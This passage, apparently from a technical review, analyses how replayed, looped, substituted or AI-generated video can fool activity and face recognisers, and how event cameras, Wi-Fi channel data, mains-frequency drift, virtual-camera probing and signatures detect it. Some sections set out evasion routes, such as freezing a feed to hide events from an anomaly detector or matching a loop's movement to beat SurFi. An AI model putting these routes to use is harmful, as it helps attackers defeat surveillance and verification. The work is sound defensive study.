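Events from a live scene can come at any time, depending on how fast the brightness changes, while events from the screen come only at multiples of 20 milliseconds. If each new picture changes a pixel's brightness just enough for one event, that pixel's events are about 20 milliseconds apart. A real liquid-crystal display takes a few milliseconds to change, which would spread out each group of events but leave gaps between the groups.

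The timing of changes across neighbouring pixels also differs. If a real leg kicks across the picture at 1,000 pixels a second, its edge reaches a new pixel every millisecond. On a screen, the leg jumps 20 pixels at a time, and all the pixels it jumps across change together.

Real recordings contain these steps. Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues analysed event recordings of handwritten digits moving on a monitor and found a clear peak at 75 Hz, the monitor's refresh rate (*Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*, 2015). Hu, Liu and colleagues played 6,676 clips of people performing 50 types of action on a 60 Hz monitor and recorded them with an event camera (*DVS Benchmark Datasets for Object Tracking, Action Recognition, and Object Recognition*, 2016). The clips ran at 30 frames per second, and the one action recording they analysed for timing had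 bursts of events at around 30 and 60 Hz. They made the recordings as a benchmark and did not compare them with live actions.

The effect can also be weak. Serrano-Gotarredona and Linares-Barranco (2015), in *Poker-DVS and MNIST-DVS. Their History, How They Were Made, and Other Details*, describe making the digit recordings that Orchard and colleagues analysed. They expected a burst at every refresh but found only a slight grouping of events every 13.33 milliseconds, clear only in a frequency analysis. They moved the digits slowly, so few pixels changed at each refresh. They also set the monitor to its highest contrast to keep its pixels from switching off periodically, and placed the camera so that several monitor pixels fell on each camera pixel. Detecting a replay of slow movement might therefore require a longer recording, or a detector that looks for periodic timing.

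### Banding and flicker in ordinary video

A camera running at 30 frames per second takes a picture every 33.3 milliseconds. A replay at 50 frames per second changes once or twice in that time, so the camera cannot measure when each change happened. Most phone cameras can still record some of the display's timing indirectly, because they read their sensor one row at a time.

Many OLED displays control their brightness by rapidly switching their light on and off. Suppose a display does this 240 times a second, and a camera takes 1/60 of a second to read 1,080 rows. The light goes through four cycles during the readout, so the picture contains four dark bands, 270 rows apart. Unlike moiré, these bands come from a mismatch in timing.

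The bands depend heavily on the exposure. If each row in this example collected light for 1/60 of a second, it would receive four complete cycles, and every row would be equally bright. In *RIFLE*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used longer exposures to photograph advertising displays without bands, and paired these pictures with banded short exposures of the same displays. *VDFP* (2026) reports that a shorter exposure usually makes banding worse in video. A replay filmed in a dim room, where the camera needs a long exposure, may therefore have little banding.

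In video, the bands can also move. Baudry, Chupeau and colleagues (2014) describe scrolling stripes and a periodic change in brightness in films pirated by pointing a camcorder at a screen. *Flicker Forensics for Camcorder Piracy* models this flicker and relates it to the screen's backlight frequency and the camera's readout time.

Flicker alone is poor evidence of a screen, because mains-powered lamps often flicker at 100 or 120 Hz. A juggler's video from a sports hall could show bands with no display nearby. *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (2026) describes how automatic exposure and video compression can also change the brightness from frame to frame, which creates false flicker frequencies at multiples of the frame rate. At 30 frames per second, one of these multiples is 120 Hz, which is also the flicker frequency of a lamp on a 60 Hz supply.

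### The 2026 test on replayed faces

*Event-based Liveness Detection using Temporal Ocular Dynamics* (Mastropasqua, Bugueno-Cordova and colleagues, 2026) presents a replay detector for event cameras. The live recordings come from RGBE-Gaze, an existing dataset of 66 people who sat 60 to 80 centimetres from a screen. They watched either a moving target or targets that appeared in random places, while an event camera and a 50-frame-per-second colour camera recorded them simultaneously.

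Mastropasqua and colleagues selected 17 of the 66 people and used one recording of each task per person, about 60 seconds for the random targets and 100 seconds for the moving target. They played the colour videos on a single 60 Hz LCD screen and filmed it with the same model of event camera. Each face filled about the same area as in the live recording. They used a black background and set the screen to its lowest brightness.

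They then compared live and replayed recordings in windows of 33 milliseconds, using three features of the face and eye regions:

- The event rate is the number of events in a given time. It was typically lower in the replays, which the researchers attribute to the screen's limited brightness.
- The polarity balance compares rises in brightness with falls. They plot it but report no separate finding for it.
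- The inter-event interval is the time between events at the same pixel. In the replays it was close to the 20 milliseconds between frames of the original video, while in the live recordings it was much shorter.

The event rate was low partly because the researchers chose to make the screen dim. The interval is better evidence of a display, but it would not have been exactly 20 milliseconds each time unless the screen adjusted its refresh rate. A 60 Hz screen refreshes six times while a 50-frame-per-second video supplies five pictures, so at a fixed rate it must have shown four pictures for 16.7 milliseconds each and the fifth for 33.3, which averages 20. This uneven rhythm could be a further sign of a replay, though the researchers did not examine it.

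Mastropasqua and colleagues trained a spiking neural network to separate live from replayed recordings, rather than using the three features as their final detector. The artificial neurons in this kind of network accumulate incoming signals and fire when the total reaches a threshold. The team also trained a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, on either colour frames or images made from events.

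| Network and input | Time window | APCER | BPCER | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network, events | Full | 4.2% | 5.1% | 4.65% |
| Spiking network, events | 100 ms | 6.9% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Transformer, colour frames | Not applicable | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Transformer, pictures made from events | 100 ms | 10.2% | 8.5% | 9.35% |

The best version classified 95.37% of samples correctly, but with a BPCER of about 5%, most of its alarms would be false if replays were rare. The evidence for event cameras in the table is also weaker than the best result suggests. With 100 milliseconds of events, the spiking network did only slightly better than the transformer on colour frames, and the transformer did worse with events than with colour. The version with the lowest error used events, but it also used a different network and a longer recording.

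According to the study's description of the data, one model of camera filmed the live colour videos and another filmed the replays. If the transformer used these videos, it could have learned to tell the cameras apart, which would make its task too easy. The event recordings avoid this problem because the same model of camera captured both the live scenes and the replays. They still differed in room lighting and screen brightness, so the spiking network may have used those differences as well as the timing.

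The test was also very small. The researchers split the 17 people 80:20 between training and validation, so the results come from only three or four people. At two replays per person, that makes six to eight replayed recordings, and missing even one would give an APCER of at least 12.5%. The reported 4.2% must come from shorter pieces of the recordings or from an average over several runs. Either way, the figures are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a wider population, and they don't show how it would perform on a second display.

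The detector is half of a proposed system that would also ask the user to blink or make a quick eye movement. On live recordings, Mastropasqua and colleagues located blinks with an F1 score of 95.35%. (F1 combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of real blinks found.) Their best method for quick eye movements scored 89.65% on the same split. They did not test the request and the replay detector together, so the error rate of the whole system is unknown.

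The researchers also doubt that the simple features would be enough for a robust detector. A brighter screen could raise the event rate, and noise added to the video could create extra events. A faster display with a higher video frame rate could shorten the intervals, bringing them closer to those in a live recording. At 120 frames a second, for instance, the movement would still be in steps, but they would be 8.3 milliseconds apart. The researchers call the work exploratory and plan to test other screens, refresh rates and lighting.

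### Moving bodies

A detector based on timing might work better on a juggler than on a face. A leg moves much further between frames than an eyelid does, so a replay would make larger groups of pixels change at once. *Event-based Vision* (2019), a survey, also lists reduced motion blur as an advantage of event cameras, and blur was one of the difficulties for the juggling detector. The check would not need a visible face, because it could use the timing of events from any moving part of the body.

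Detection by timing would probably work less well when little moves. A driver watching the road produces few events to time. An empty corridor produces almost none, and so does a recording of it on a screen that does not flicker. Camera shake could also hide the display's steps, because it moves every edge in view continuously across the sensor, including the edges of a picture on a screen. This would affect a hand-held phone but not one propped up for an exercise app. Flickering lamps could cause false alarms by adding periodic events to a live recording.

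No published study appears to have tested an event-based action recogniser on both live actions and replays of the same actions. Existing datasets contain one or the other. *Event Stream based Human Action Recognition* (2024) presents 124,625 live recordings of 150 activities, with varied viewpoints, lighting, speeds, camera movements and flashes. *DarkShake-DVS* (2026) uses a hand-held camera to record 15 people performing 62 types of action in dim light. Neither lists displays among its test conditions.

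Other collections consist entirely of filmed screens. *Graph-based Spatial-temporal Feature Learning for Neuromorphic Vision Sensing* (2019) introduced UCF101-DVS and HMDB51-DVS, which were made by playing two well-known sets of action videos on a monitor in front of an event camera. A recogniser trained on these sees thousands of replays, each labelled with the action it shows. It is therefore trained to accept replays, even though its sensor can record the display's timing.

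These collections are still in use. *Fire on Motion* (2026) tests recognisers on both, although it describes UCF101-DVS as the output of a simulator. *Event Voxel Set Transformer for Spatiotemporal Representation Learning on Event Streams* (2023) warns that the frame rate of the original videos limits them. A developer could train a replay detector on one of these collections and a live one, but the two would also differ in their people, actions, rooms and cameras. To isolate the display's effect, researchers would have to record people live, as Mastropasqua and colleagues' source did, and then replay the same performances.

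Hardware availability is a more immediate obstacle. In 2016, Hu and colleagues wrote that event cameras were available only as research prototypes. Companies including Prophesee and Sony now sell them, but almost all phones, webcams and surveillance cameras have ordinary sensors, so the developer of an exercise app cannot assume that users have an event camera. They are more plausible in fixed installations such as examination halls and car cabins, where the operator or manufacturer chooses the camera.

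### Depth and infrared sensors

Depth and infrared sensors can also detect a screen, but by its shape or material rather than its timing. A depth sensor measures the distance to each point in its view, so a screen registers as flat whatever it shows. An infrared camera with its own lamp records how surfaces reflect infrared light. Displays emit very little infrared, so the camera mostly records the glass of the screen, not the person in the video. Neither check depends on the display's refresh rate, so a faster screen would not help an attacker.

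*FMA-Net* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), another study of faces, combines colour, depth and infrared pictures to detect presentation attacks. Many devices lack some of these sensors, so the system uses the colour picture to estimate what a missing sensor would have recorded. With 70% of sensor inputs missing, its average error was 3.22% across four patterns of missing data. With no real depth or infrared data, its error was 5.23%, compared with 5.99% for the best competing method.

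These figures cover all face attacks, so we cannot tell from them how many replays got through. The estimated depth also adds no new measurement of the scene. A depth sensor could detect that a convincing picture of a person is flat, but an estimate from the same picture might give it the shape of a body. Gao and colleagues found that part of their method had limited benefits on a different dataset. Chong, Hsu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing via Cross-Modal Feature Transitions* that combined colour, infrared and depth data often vary more between settings than data from a single type of camera, so systems with extra sensors still need cross-dataset tests.

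Flatness should be easier to detect with a whole body than with a face. Someone doing push-ups towards the camera spans more than a metre of depth, while a face spans only a few centimetres. A depth sensor would need enough range to measure this from across a room. Many depth sensors also project their own infrared light, which bright sunlight can overwhelm, so they might fail on a football pitch. Mastropasqua and colleagues mounted a camera that can measure depth beside their event cameras, but they report no depth results, so the study does not show which sensor would have detected more of the same replays.

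## Recordings substituted for the camera's live feed

When an attacker replaces the camera's signal with a recording, the camera never films a display, so detectors trained on the moiré, glare or liquid-crystal smear this would produce cannot detect the attack. If the recording comes from the same camera, its viewpoint, lens and sensor noise also match the live picture.

To replace a camera's live feed with a recording, an attacker needs control of the camera's software, the cable, the network or the device that receives the video. *SurFi* (Lakshmanan, Bang and colleagues, 2019) cites two public demonstrations at security conferences. In 2013, researchers exploited a flaw in a surveillance camera's web interface to replace its live picture with a still image of an empty scene. In 2015, another group looped a live feed by tapping the camera's Ethernet cable without breaking the connection.

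Substituted footage can be flawless, so most defences compare it with something the attacker has not replaced, such as Wi-Fi signals in the room. None of the studies below tested a model that names or counts actions. The surveillance studies come closest, because they use pose estimators or models that flag unusual events. The virtual-camera studies concern face verification.

### A frozen feed and an anomaly detector

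A video anomaly detector learns what normal footage of a place looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it. A common type predicts the next frame and measures how closely the real frame matches it. Unexpected behavior makes the match worse, which triggers the alarm.

A frozen picture is very easy to predict. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022) froze the part of a test video where a detector had found an anomaly. The match between the predicted and actual frames no longer fell, so nothing triggered an alarm. The test used one video and a simulated freeze, so it shows that the effect exists but not how often it would hide an event.

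Slowing the video, speeding it up or lowering its resolution had the opposite effect, making the frames harder to predict and causing false alarms. Even repeating one frame in every ten, which a viewer would not notice, reduced one detector's area under the curve (AUC) from 0.885 to 0.831. A clumsy substitution could therefore set off an alarm when it starts or ends, although Mumcu and colleagues point out that such disturbances look almost the same as an ordinary bad connection.

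A frozen feed should be easy to detect without a neural network. Sensor noise makes every live frame slightly different from the last, so a long run of identical frames means something is wrong. A loop of several minutes is harder to detect because its frames do differ. Software could search older footage for a match, but Lakshmanan and colleagues consider this impractical, since a camera facing an empty corridor keeps producing nearly identical genuine frames.

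### How SurFi compares video with Wi-Fi

SurFi checks the video against the Wi-Fi signals in the same room. Wi-Fi spreads its signal over many narrow radio bands, and a receiver can measure how the room changes the signal in each one. These measurements are called channel state information. Human bodies reflect Wi-Fi, so the measurements fluctuate when someone moves.

The system continuously removes noise from the Wi-Fi measurements and waits for a sign of movement. It ignores the video at this stage, because the video may be false. OpenPose, a widely used pose estimator, finds 25 body points in each video frame. SurFi then keeps only the body point that moves most and the radio band with the most energy, which reduces the comparison to two wavy lines. From each line it extracts three attributes:

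- The start time is when the movement begins. In the video, this is when the energy of the movement rises to ten times its recent average.
- The end time is when the movement stops.
- The main frequency is the strongest rate of repetition. An arm that goes up and down six times in ten seconds has a main frequency of 0.6 Hz.

SurFi gives one point for each attribute on which the video and the Wi-Fi signal agree closely enough. With V for video and W for Wi-Fi, the score is:

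score = [|start_V − start_W| ≤ 2.5 s] + [|end_V − end_W| ≤ 2 s] + [|frequency_V − frequency_W| ≤ 0.25 Hz]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so the score ranges from 0 to 3. Lakshmanan and colleagues chose the thresholds that best separated live from looped video in their experiments.

In a constructed example, a person in the room thumps a table once a second, from 8 to 28 seconds after the recording begins. The live video shows the thumping with small measurement errors, while the looped video shows someone slowly raising and lowering an arm.

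| Attribute | Wi-Fi | Live video | Point | Looped video | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start time | 8.0 s | 8.9 s | 1 | 13.0 s | 0 |
| End time | 28.0 s | 27.2 s | 1 | 29.5 s | 1 |
| Main frequency | 1.00 Hz | 1.05 Hz | 1 | 0.60 Hz | 0 |
| Score | | | 3 | | 1 |

The looped video gets a point because the two movements happen to end within 2 seconds of each other. SurFi reduces the effect of such coincidences by averaging the scores of several events before it decides whether the feed is a loop.

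SurFi finds the main frequency in the video and then searches the Wi-Fi signal only in a band around that frequency, so a suspect video can influence the Wi-Fi result it is checked against. If the band were very narrow, the two frequencies would always agree. The paper does not give the width, but the low scores for looped videos suggest that the band was wide enough to reveal a mismatch.

### The experiment and its results

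Lakshmanan and colleagues tested SurFi in an office measuring 4.9 by 2.6 metres, with two laptops 1.6 metres apart as the Wi-Fi transmitter and receiver. A phone on the wall served as the surveillance camera. Four participants performed three movements at rates the researchers gave them: raising and lowering an arm at 0.6 Hz, thumping a table at 1 Hz and clapping at 1.6 Hz. Each participant did each movement 21 times, for 84 live trials per movement and 252 in total.

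The researchers simulated a looped video by pairing the Wi-Fi signal of one trial with the video of another, rather than replacing a real camera feed. They paired each of the 84 Wi-Fi recordings of a movement with all 168 videos of the other two movements, which gave 14,112 attack pairs per movement. Despite their large number, the pairs all come from the same 252 recordings of four people in one room.

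| Movement in the room | Mean score, live video | Mean score, looped video |
|---|---|---|
| Arm up and down | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| Thumping a table | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| Clapping | 2.8 | 0.79 |

With a threshold that allowed false alarms on at most 0.1% of live videos, SurFi detected 36% of loops from a single event and 98.8% from five. For five events, this is an APCER of 1.2% and a BPCER of 0.1%. The researchers had not recorded any five-event sequences, so they joined single events at random. The 0.1% therefore also depends on recombined recordings. One false alarm among 252 separate live events would have been a rate of 0.4%.

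If SurFi made one five-event decision every five minutes in a shop open 12 hours a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about one false alarm a week, which a guard could investigate. The delay is a bigger problem. Each trial lasted 10 to 30 seconds, so five take a few minutes, and a thief may need less time than that.

### Replays of the same movement

In every attack pair, the looped recording showed a different movement from the one in the room. The three frequencies were at least 0.4 Hz apart, which is more than the 0.25 Hz threshold, so a loop could rarely earn the point for frequency and had to score through coincidences in timing.

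The design makes it possible to calculate how often the times matched by chance. The movements started at random times between 5 and 15 seconds and ended at random times between 25 and 35 seconds. Two random times in a 10-second range fall within 2.5 seconds of each other with probability 1 − 0.75², or about 44%, and within 2 seconds with probability 1 − 0.8², or 36%. A loop's expected score is the sum of these probabilities, 0.80, which is almost exactly what SurFi measured.

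The same calculation reproduces the detection rates. A loop agrees on neither time with a probability of 0.5625 × 0.64, or 36%, which is the reported detection rate for one event. Evidently, SurFi had to limit alarms to scores of 0 to keep false alarms so low. Over five events the maximum total is 15, and an alarm on any total of 7 or less would catch 98.8% of loops, which also matches the reported rate. The paper does not state this threshold, but the match suggests that the one used was close to 7.

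A loop of the same movement would also get the frequency point each time, raising its expected score from 0.8 to 1.8. With the threshold unchanged, SurFi would detect none of these loops using one event and only about 17% using five. Raising the threshold to detect more loops would also cause more live videos to fall below it.

This estimate assumes that the frequencies always match, as they would for two recordings of someone clapping at the same prescribed speed. In a real shop, people rarely repeat a movement at a steady rate, so the frequency would be less useful for detecting any loop, and SurFi would depend more on the times.

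Lakshmanan and colleagues consider an intruder who copies the movements in the looped video, and argue that even small differences would show in the attributes. Such differences may show in the exact times, but the thresholds of 2 and 2.5 seconds allow fairly large differences in timing. They left more sophisticated attacks to future work.

### Empty rooms

The typical surveillance loop shows an empty room while an intruder walks through the real one. SurFi's experiment did not include this case, since a person was moving in every looped video. It should be easier to detect than the cases tested, because the Wi-Fi signal would show movement while OpenPose would find nobody in the video. The video would then provide no start time, end time or frequency to compare with the Wi-Fi signal, and a system could treat that as a mismatch and raise an alarm.

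It would then need another way to account for movement outside the camera's view. In tests with the receiver at three distances from a corridor outside the room, people in the corridor had almost no effect on it at 3.6 and 5 metres but often triggered an event at 0.9 metres. With a badly placed receiver, someone walking past a locked vault would look just like an intruder inside it. SurFi assumes that the camera covers the whole area, which rules out blind spots inside the room but not movement behind a wall.

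In the reverse case, an attacker plays a recording of activity while nobody is moving. They might want to show a guard on patrol, or a student exercising, when the room is empty. SurFi would never check such a video, because it compares the video with the Wi-Fi signal only when that signal shows movement. To protect an activity recogniser that awards credit for activity, SurFi would also have to make the comparison whenever the video shows movement.

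### Later systems that use Wi-Fi

The 2025 review *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* criticises SurFi for reacting slowly and being unable to locate the false part of a picture. Secure-Pose, developed in *Forgery Attack Detection in Surveillance Video Streams Using Wi-Fi Channel State Information* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022), addresses both problems. It estimates the positions of people's joints from the Wi-Fi signal and compares them with those OpenPose finds in the video. OpenPose also provides the training labels, so nobody has to mark joints by hand.

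Secure-Pose's test was more realistic than SurFi's. Zero to four people sat, walked or waved freely in two offices and a corridor, with about half an hour of recordings in each place. The researchers made playback attacks by swapping randomly chosen clips of 12 frames. Secure-Pose caught 99.3% of the swapped clips and falsely flagged 1.0% of the genuine ones. In one example, the video showed an empty background, and Secure-Pose detected that three people were missing. SurFi's test left out this case, but the Secure-Pose paper gives no separate detection rate for it.

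Secure-Pose needs only 1.6 seconds of video for a decision, so it can make 2,250 decisions an hour. At that pace, a false alarm rate of 1.0% would produce more than 20 false alarms an hour. Requiring several suspicious clips in a row would reduce that number but slow detection somewhat.

The results also apply only to locations used in training. Huang and colleagues trained and tested a separate version for each location, and the different walls and furniture in a new room would change the Wi-Fi reflections. They used 70% of the clips for training and validation and 30% for testing. They do not report keeping all clips from a recording in the same set, so a test clip may have come from the same minute as a training clip.

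Two later systems try to solve this. Secure-Mask, from *Self-supervised Multi-Modal Video Forgery Attack Detection* (2022), learns from movement in the video without hand-made labels, so an operator can retrain it after moving the furniture. Its reported accuracy is 94.38%. *Nowhere to Hide*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues, presents WiSil, which reconstructs the outline of a moving object from Wi-Fi and compares it with the outline in the video. Because this method doesn't depend on human joints, it can also detect a robot. The paper reports an accuracy of over 95% and describes the system as robust to new surroundings and people. *Real-Time Video Forgery Detection via Vision-WiFi Silhouette Correspondence* (*IEEE Transactions on Mobile Computing*, 2025) appears from its title to continue this work.

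All four systems rely on the Wi-Fi signal being genuine. SurFi's designers assumed this in 2019 because they knew of no attack that faked channel state information. *Phantom-CSI Attacks against Wireless Liveness Detection* (He and Fang, 2023) has since shown that an attacker can fake it to match a false video, which reduced one such system's detection rate from 100% to 4.4%. The attack requires radio equipment as well as control of the video feed, so Wi-Fi checks still make substitution harder. But SurFi's 98.8% applies only when the attacker does not fake the Wi-Fi signal. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, nevertheless calls using radio signals to check video a promising direction.

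An exercise app could apply the same idea with a motion sensor in a watch. A student who played a recording of jumping jacks would then have to move his wrist in time with it, which is easier than doing the exercise but harder than sitting still.

### Mains frequency as a timestamp

Wi-Fi checks work only when somebody is moving. *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* proposes a check that would also work in an empty corridor. The check uses the frequency of mains electricity, which is nominally 60 Hz in the United States and 50 Hz in most of Europe and Asia. The actual frequency drifts constantly as supply and demand change, by up to about 0.02 Hz in the United States, and the drift is the same throughout a power grid.

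Many recordings capture the drift in mains frequency, because microphones pick up the hum of mains-powered equipment and cameras record the flicker of lamps. The proposed detector extracts the frequency from the surveillance recording and compares it with a simultaneous measurement from the power supply. In live footage, the two should rise and fall together. A recording made ten minutes earlier contains the drift from that time, so its correlation with the current measurement should be low. The detector repeats the comparison over a sliding window, so it can raise an alarm during the attack.

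Two other familiar checks would fail against the attack in this study. Sensor noise can identify the camera that made a recording, but the same camera made both the live video and the replay. A watermark can reveal only changes made after the system adds it, and the attacker replaces the frames before then.

The drift is so small that measuring it takes time. A basic frequency analysis of 10 seconds of sound can separate only frequencies at least 0.1 Hz apart, which is five times the drift. To separate frequencies 0.02 Hz apart, it needs 50 seconds of sound. Better estimation methods shorten this, as does measuring a higher multiple of the hum, because the drift is ten times as large at 600 Hz. However, a shorter window generally gives a noisier result, so the operator has to trade speed against reliability.

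Detection also requires mains hum or flicker. A camera in daylight with no microphone records neither, and some modern lamps barely flicker. Sound can reveal a replay only if the attacker replaces the sound along with the picture, as in the study's attack. If the sound stayed live, the detector would have to rely on flicker.

The study assumes the attacker has taken over the camera, yet its proposed detector extracts the mains frequency on the camera itself or a similar device on site. Such an attacker could probably disable the detector or change its output. It would be safer to run the detector on a separate device that receives the video.

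The researchers built a prototype and call the results encouraging, but the study gives no detection or false alarm rates and refers readers to a companion paper for them. They demonstrated the attack mainly indoors, with a still background. The attack would be harder on a busy street, because the attacker needs a recent stretch of video in which nothing moves.

### Virtual cameras and session metadata

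An attacker who owns the device can install virtual-camera software that delivers a video file to an exercise app or a website, so he doesn't have to break into anything.

Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, tried to recognise virtual cameras by how they respond to commands, without examining the picture. Their web application asks the camera to change its frame height and frame rate several times, and records the requested value, the value the browser reports, the value the camera delivers and the response time. A virtual camera can often respond faster than a physical one, which usually needs time to reconfigure its hardware. Virtual cameras also sometimes report a change they have not made.

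The paper shows one session with a real camera and one with a virtual camera, both on the same operating system and browser. The real camera took between 1.7 and 210 units of time, probably milliseconds, to respond to each of six requests, and four of the responses took more than 90. The virtual camera responded to each request in 0.8 to 1.6 units. It also kept delivering pictures 360 pixels high when the application requested 640, 1,001 and 3,001.

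Genuine sessions and attacks were harder to tell apart in the full collection than in these two examples. The collection contains 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks from phones and computers. Two standard machine-learning models and a combination of them, trained on 60% of the sessions and tested on 20%, all had an AUC above 0.9. The table shows how many genuine users the system rejected at three fixed APCERs. The last column assumes that 1% of sessions are attacks.

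| APCER | BPCER | Share of alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 68.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 1.1% |

Even at the most lenient setting, the model rejects about one genuine user in seven. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, who all work at the company Verigram, write that the model had a low false positive rate and would not significantly affect users, but their table contradicts this. They also report, without giving figures, that training on a larger collection noticeably improved the results.

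The mix of devices may have made the task easier than it would be in real use. Of the 234 sessions on Linux, 225 were attacks, compared with 923 of the 21,742 sessions in Chrome on Android. If response times differ between operating systems, a model could do well partly by recognising Linux. The paper does not break down the errors by platform or report a test on devices or virtual cameras absent from training. The researchers could not identify the program used in 2,078 of the attacks.

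The researchers suggest using the check at a lenient setting, as one of several layers. Fewer attacks would get through, but honest users would have to pass every layer. If a second check wrongly rejected 5% of honest users, independently of the first, the two together would reject 19%.

A virtual camera is also not proof of a replay. Iriun Webcam, one of the programs in the collection, lets a computer use a phone as its webcam. A bank may decide to forbid this, but someone exercising in front of a laptop has a good reason to put a phone on the other side of the room, and a check for virtual cameras could reject his live performance.

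### Compression traces

A video file from the internet has already been compressed, which discards fine detail and leaves faint blocks and other irregularities. *Towards secure authentication* (Husseini and Dugelay, 2025) proposes having the device supply uncompressed frames during a face check, so that a frame with traces of compression would probably come from a file.

A standard image classifier was trained on small patches from five public video collections, both uncompressed and compressed with four common methods, and then tested on a sixth collection. The first five rows below use default compression settings. The last two use H.264, the best-known method, at fixed quality levels.

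| Compression | AUC | Share of compressed pictures detected |
|---|---|---|
| H.264 | 0.979 | 97.0% |
| H.265 | 0.986 | 98.6% |
| VP8 | 0.993 | 99.8% |
| VP9 | 0.988 | 98.2% |
| MPEG-4, not used in training | 0.965 | 93.9% |
| H.264, very high quality | 0.948 | 90.3% |
| H.264, almost lossless | 0.498 | 14.3% |

The classifier generalised well to a new collection and an unfamiliar compression method, but at the highest quality it did no better than guessing because compression had left almost no traces to detect. This weakness matters more for exercise apps than for face verification, because someone who cheats with a recording of himself can choose its quality.

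The paper does not report a BPCER, but its other figures imply one. Precision, the share of flagged pictures that really were compressed, was about 87% at the default settings. If the test contained equal numbers of compressed and uncompressed pictures, the classifier must have flagged about 15% of the uncompressed ones. The last row supports this estimate, since the classifier flagged 14.3% of the almost lossless pictures, which it should flag about as often as uncompressed ones. Combining many frames might reduce the errors, unless the errors come from a feature of the camera that affects every frame.

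Husseini and Dugelay used general footage, some of it from professional cinema cameras, and did not test real sessions with a virtual camera. Their premise may also fail for many honest users, because many USB webcams and nearly all networked surveillance cameras compress the picture before the computer receives it. Uncompressed full HD video at 30 frames per second takes up roughly 750 megabits per second in a common format, far too much for most home connections, so an app would have to analyse the frames on the device, where an attacker may control the software, or upload only a few of them.

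The two methods have different weaknesses because compression traces depend on the file, while response times depend on the program that delivers it. A system could use both, but neither measures whether the action is happening now.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that a camera calculates from a video and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and changing a single pixel makes the check fail. A valid signature shows that a device with the secret key signed the video and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the scene in front of the lens was live, or even that the signed frames came through the lens.

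An old recording keeps its valid signature, so a loop of the camera's own signed video would pass a check of the signature alone. To prevent this, the receiver can send the camera a new random number at short intervals and require it in the next signature. An old recording would contain an outdated number and fail the check. This works like the challenge and response used in face verification, except that the camera responds instead of the user.

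| Source of the false video | Signature alone | Signature with a new random number |
|---|---|---|
| A file from a virtual camera without a key | Rejected | Rejected |
| The camera's own earlier signed video, inserted in the network | Accepted | Rejected |
| A recording substituted inside the camera before signing | Accepted | Accepted |
| A screen in front of the lens | Accepted | Accepted |

The third row describes the attack in the frame-forging study, where the attacker replaces frames before the camera's output is watermarked. Signing closer to the sensor leaves fewer points where an attacker can do this. The fourth row is the weakness that *FrameProv* acknowledges in its own scheme. A signature protects the path behind the lens, and it is therefore a complement to a replay detector, which examines the picture and can look for a display in front of the lens.

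For face verification, Husseini and Dugelay call signing in the hardware the ideal solution to substituted video, but say it would require hardware manufacturers, operating-system developers, software providers and anti-spoofing services to work together, which they have not yet done. In surveillance, old equipment is an additional problem. Lakshmanan and colleagues note that many installed cameras cannot protect their video all the way to the receiver and that replacing them would be prohibitively expensive, so they used the Wi-Fi already in the room.

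## Generated video refilmed from a screen

A video generator is a model that produces a clip from a text description, a picture or both, so someone using one doesn't need footage of a real person performing the action. For example, an exercise app user who can't do twenty push-ups may be able to generate a video of himself doing them. Some generators combine a photograph of one person with joint positions from a video of someone else, and show the person in the photograph making those movements. Checking whether a user has submitted the same clip before is also less effective against generated video, because every generated clip can be new.

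Apparently nobody has published a test of an activity recogniser on generated clips refilmed from a screen. The closest studies either examine generated activity without refilming it or refilm generated faces.

### How well generators render a moving body

In *HumanScore* (2026), researchers at Stanford and Peking University asked 13 video generators for clips of 51 whole-body movements, each in a gentle and an intense version. They estimated the body's pose in each frame and scored the movement on six measures, with 100 as the best score. For five of the measures, the formula is:

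score = 100 × (1 − 0.5 × frequency − 0.3 × severity − 0.2 × persistence)

Frequency is the share of frames with an error, severity is how bad the errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, and persistence is the longest unbroken run of errors as a share of the clip. If an elbow bent the wrong way for one unbroken tenth of a clip, at a severity of 0.5, the joint-angle score would be 78.

The table compares the generator with the highest overall score, OpenAI's Sora-2 and real videos from the internet.

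| Measure | Seedance 1.0 Pro fast | Sora-2 | Real videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra limbs | 94.2 | 91.9 | 100 |
| Constant bone lengths | 93.6 | 89.7 | 92.0 |
| Possible joint angles | 86.8 | 77.8 | 99.9 |
| No body parts passing through each other | 85.8 | 83.8 | 89.1 |
| Possible speeds | 97.1 | 73.9 | 97.7 |
| Smooth movement | 98.1 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| Overall | 92.6 | 81.7 | 96.2 |

Real videos fall short of 100 partly because the pose estimates contain errors. Seedance nearly matched real videos on speed and smoothness, and fell furthest short on joint angles. All the generators did worse on harder movements. A clip of someone bending backwards showed an inverted elbow, and a clip of a cartwheel showed duplicated limbs. Other typical errors, according to *PhyMotion* (2026), include sliding feet, poor balance and movements that would need impossible forces.

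The scores may overstate how well the generators perform, because the researchers dropped movements that consistently failed in preliminary checks. They also asked for a single person in a plain studio in front of a fixed camera, which makes the task easier. But someone cheating at an exercise app could choose the same simple setting. Most of the 13 generators date from 2025, so current ones are probably better.

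Many of these errors would not affect an exercise counter. A pose estimator that returns 17 joints cannot represent a third arm, and sliding feet do not affect a counter that measures only knee angles. *ExoActor* (2026) estimates body motion from generated clips and uses it to control a humanoid robot, which suggests that the poses are often good enough for other software to use. It also reports clips that show actions in the wrong order or contain extra objects. Neither study measured how often a counter or classifier would credit a generated action.

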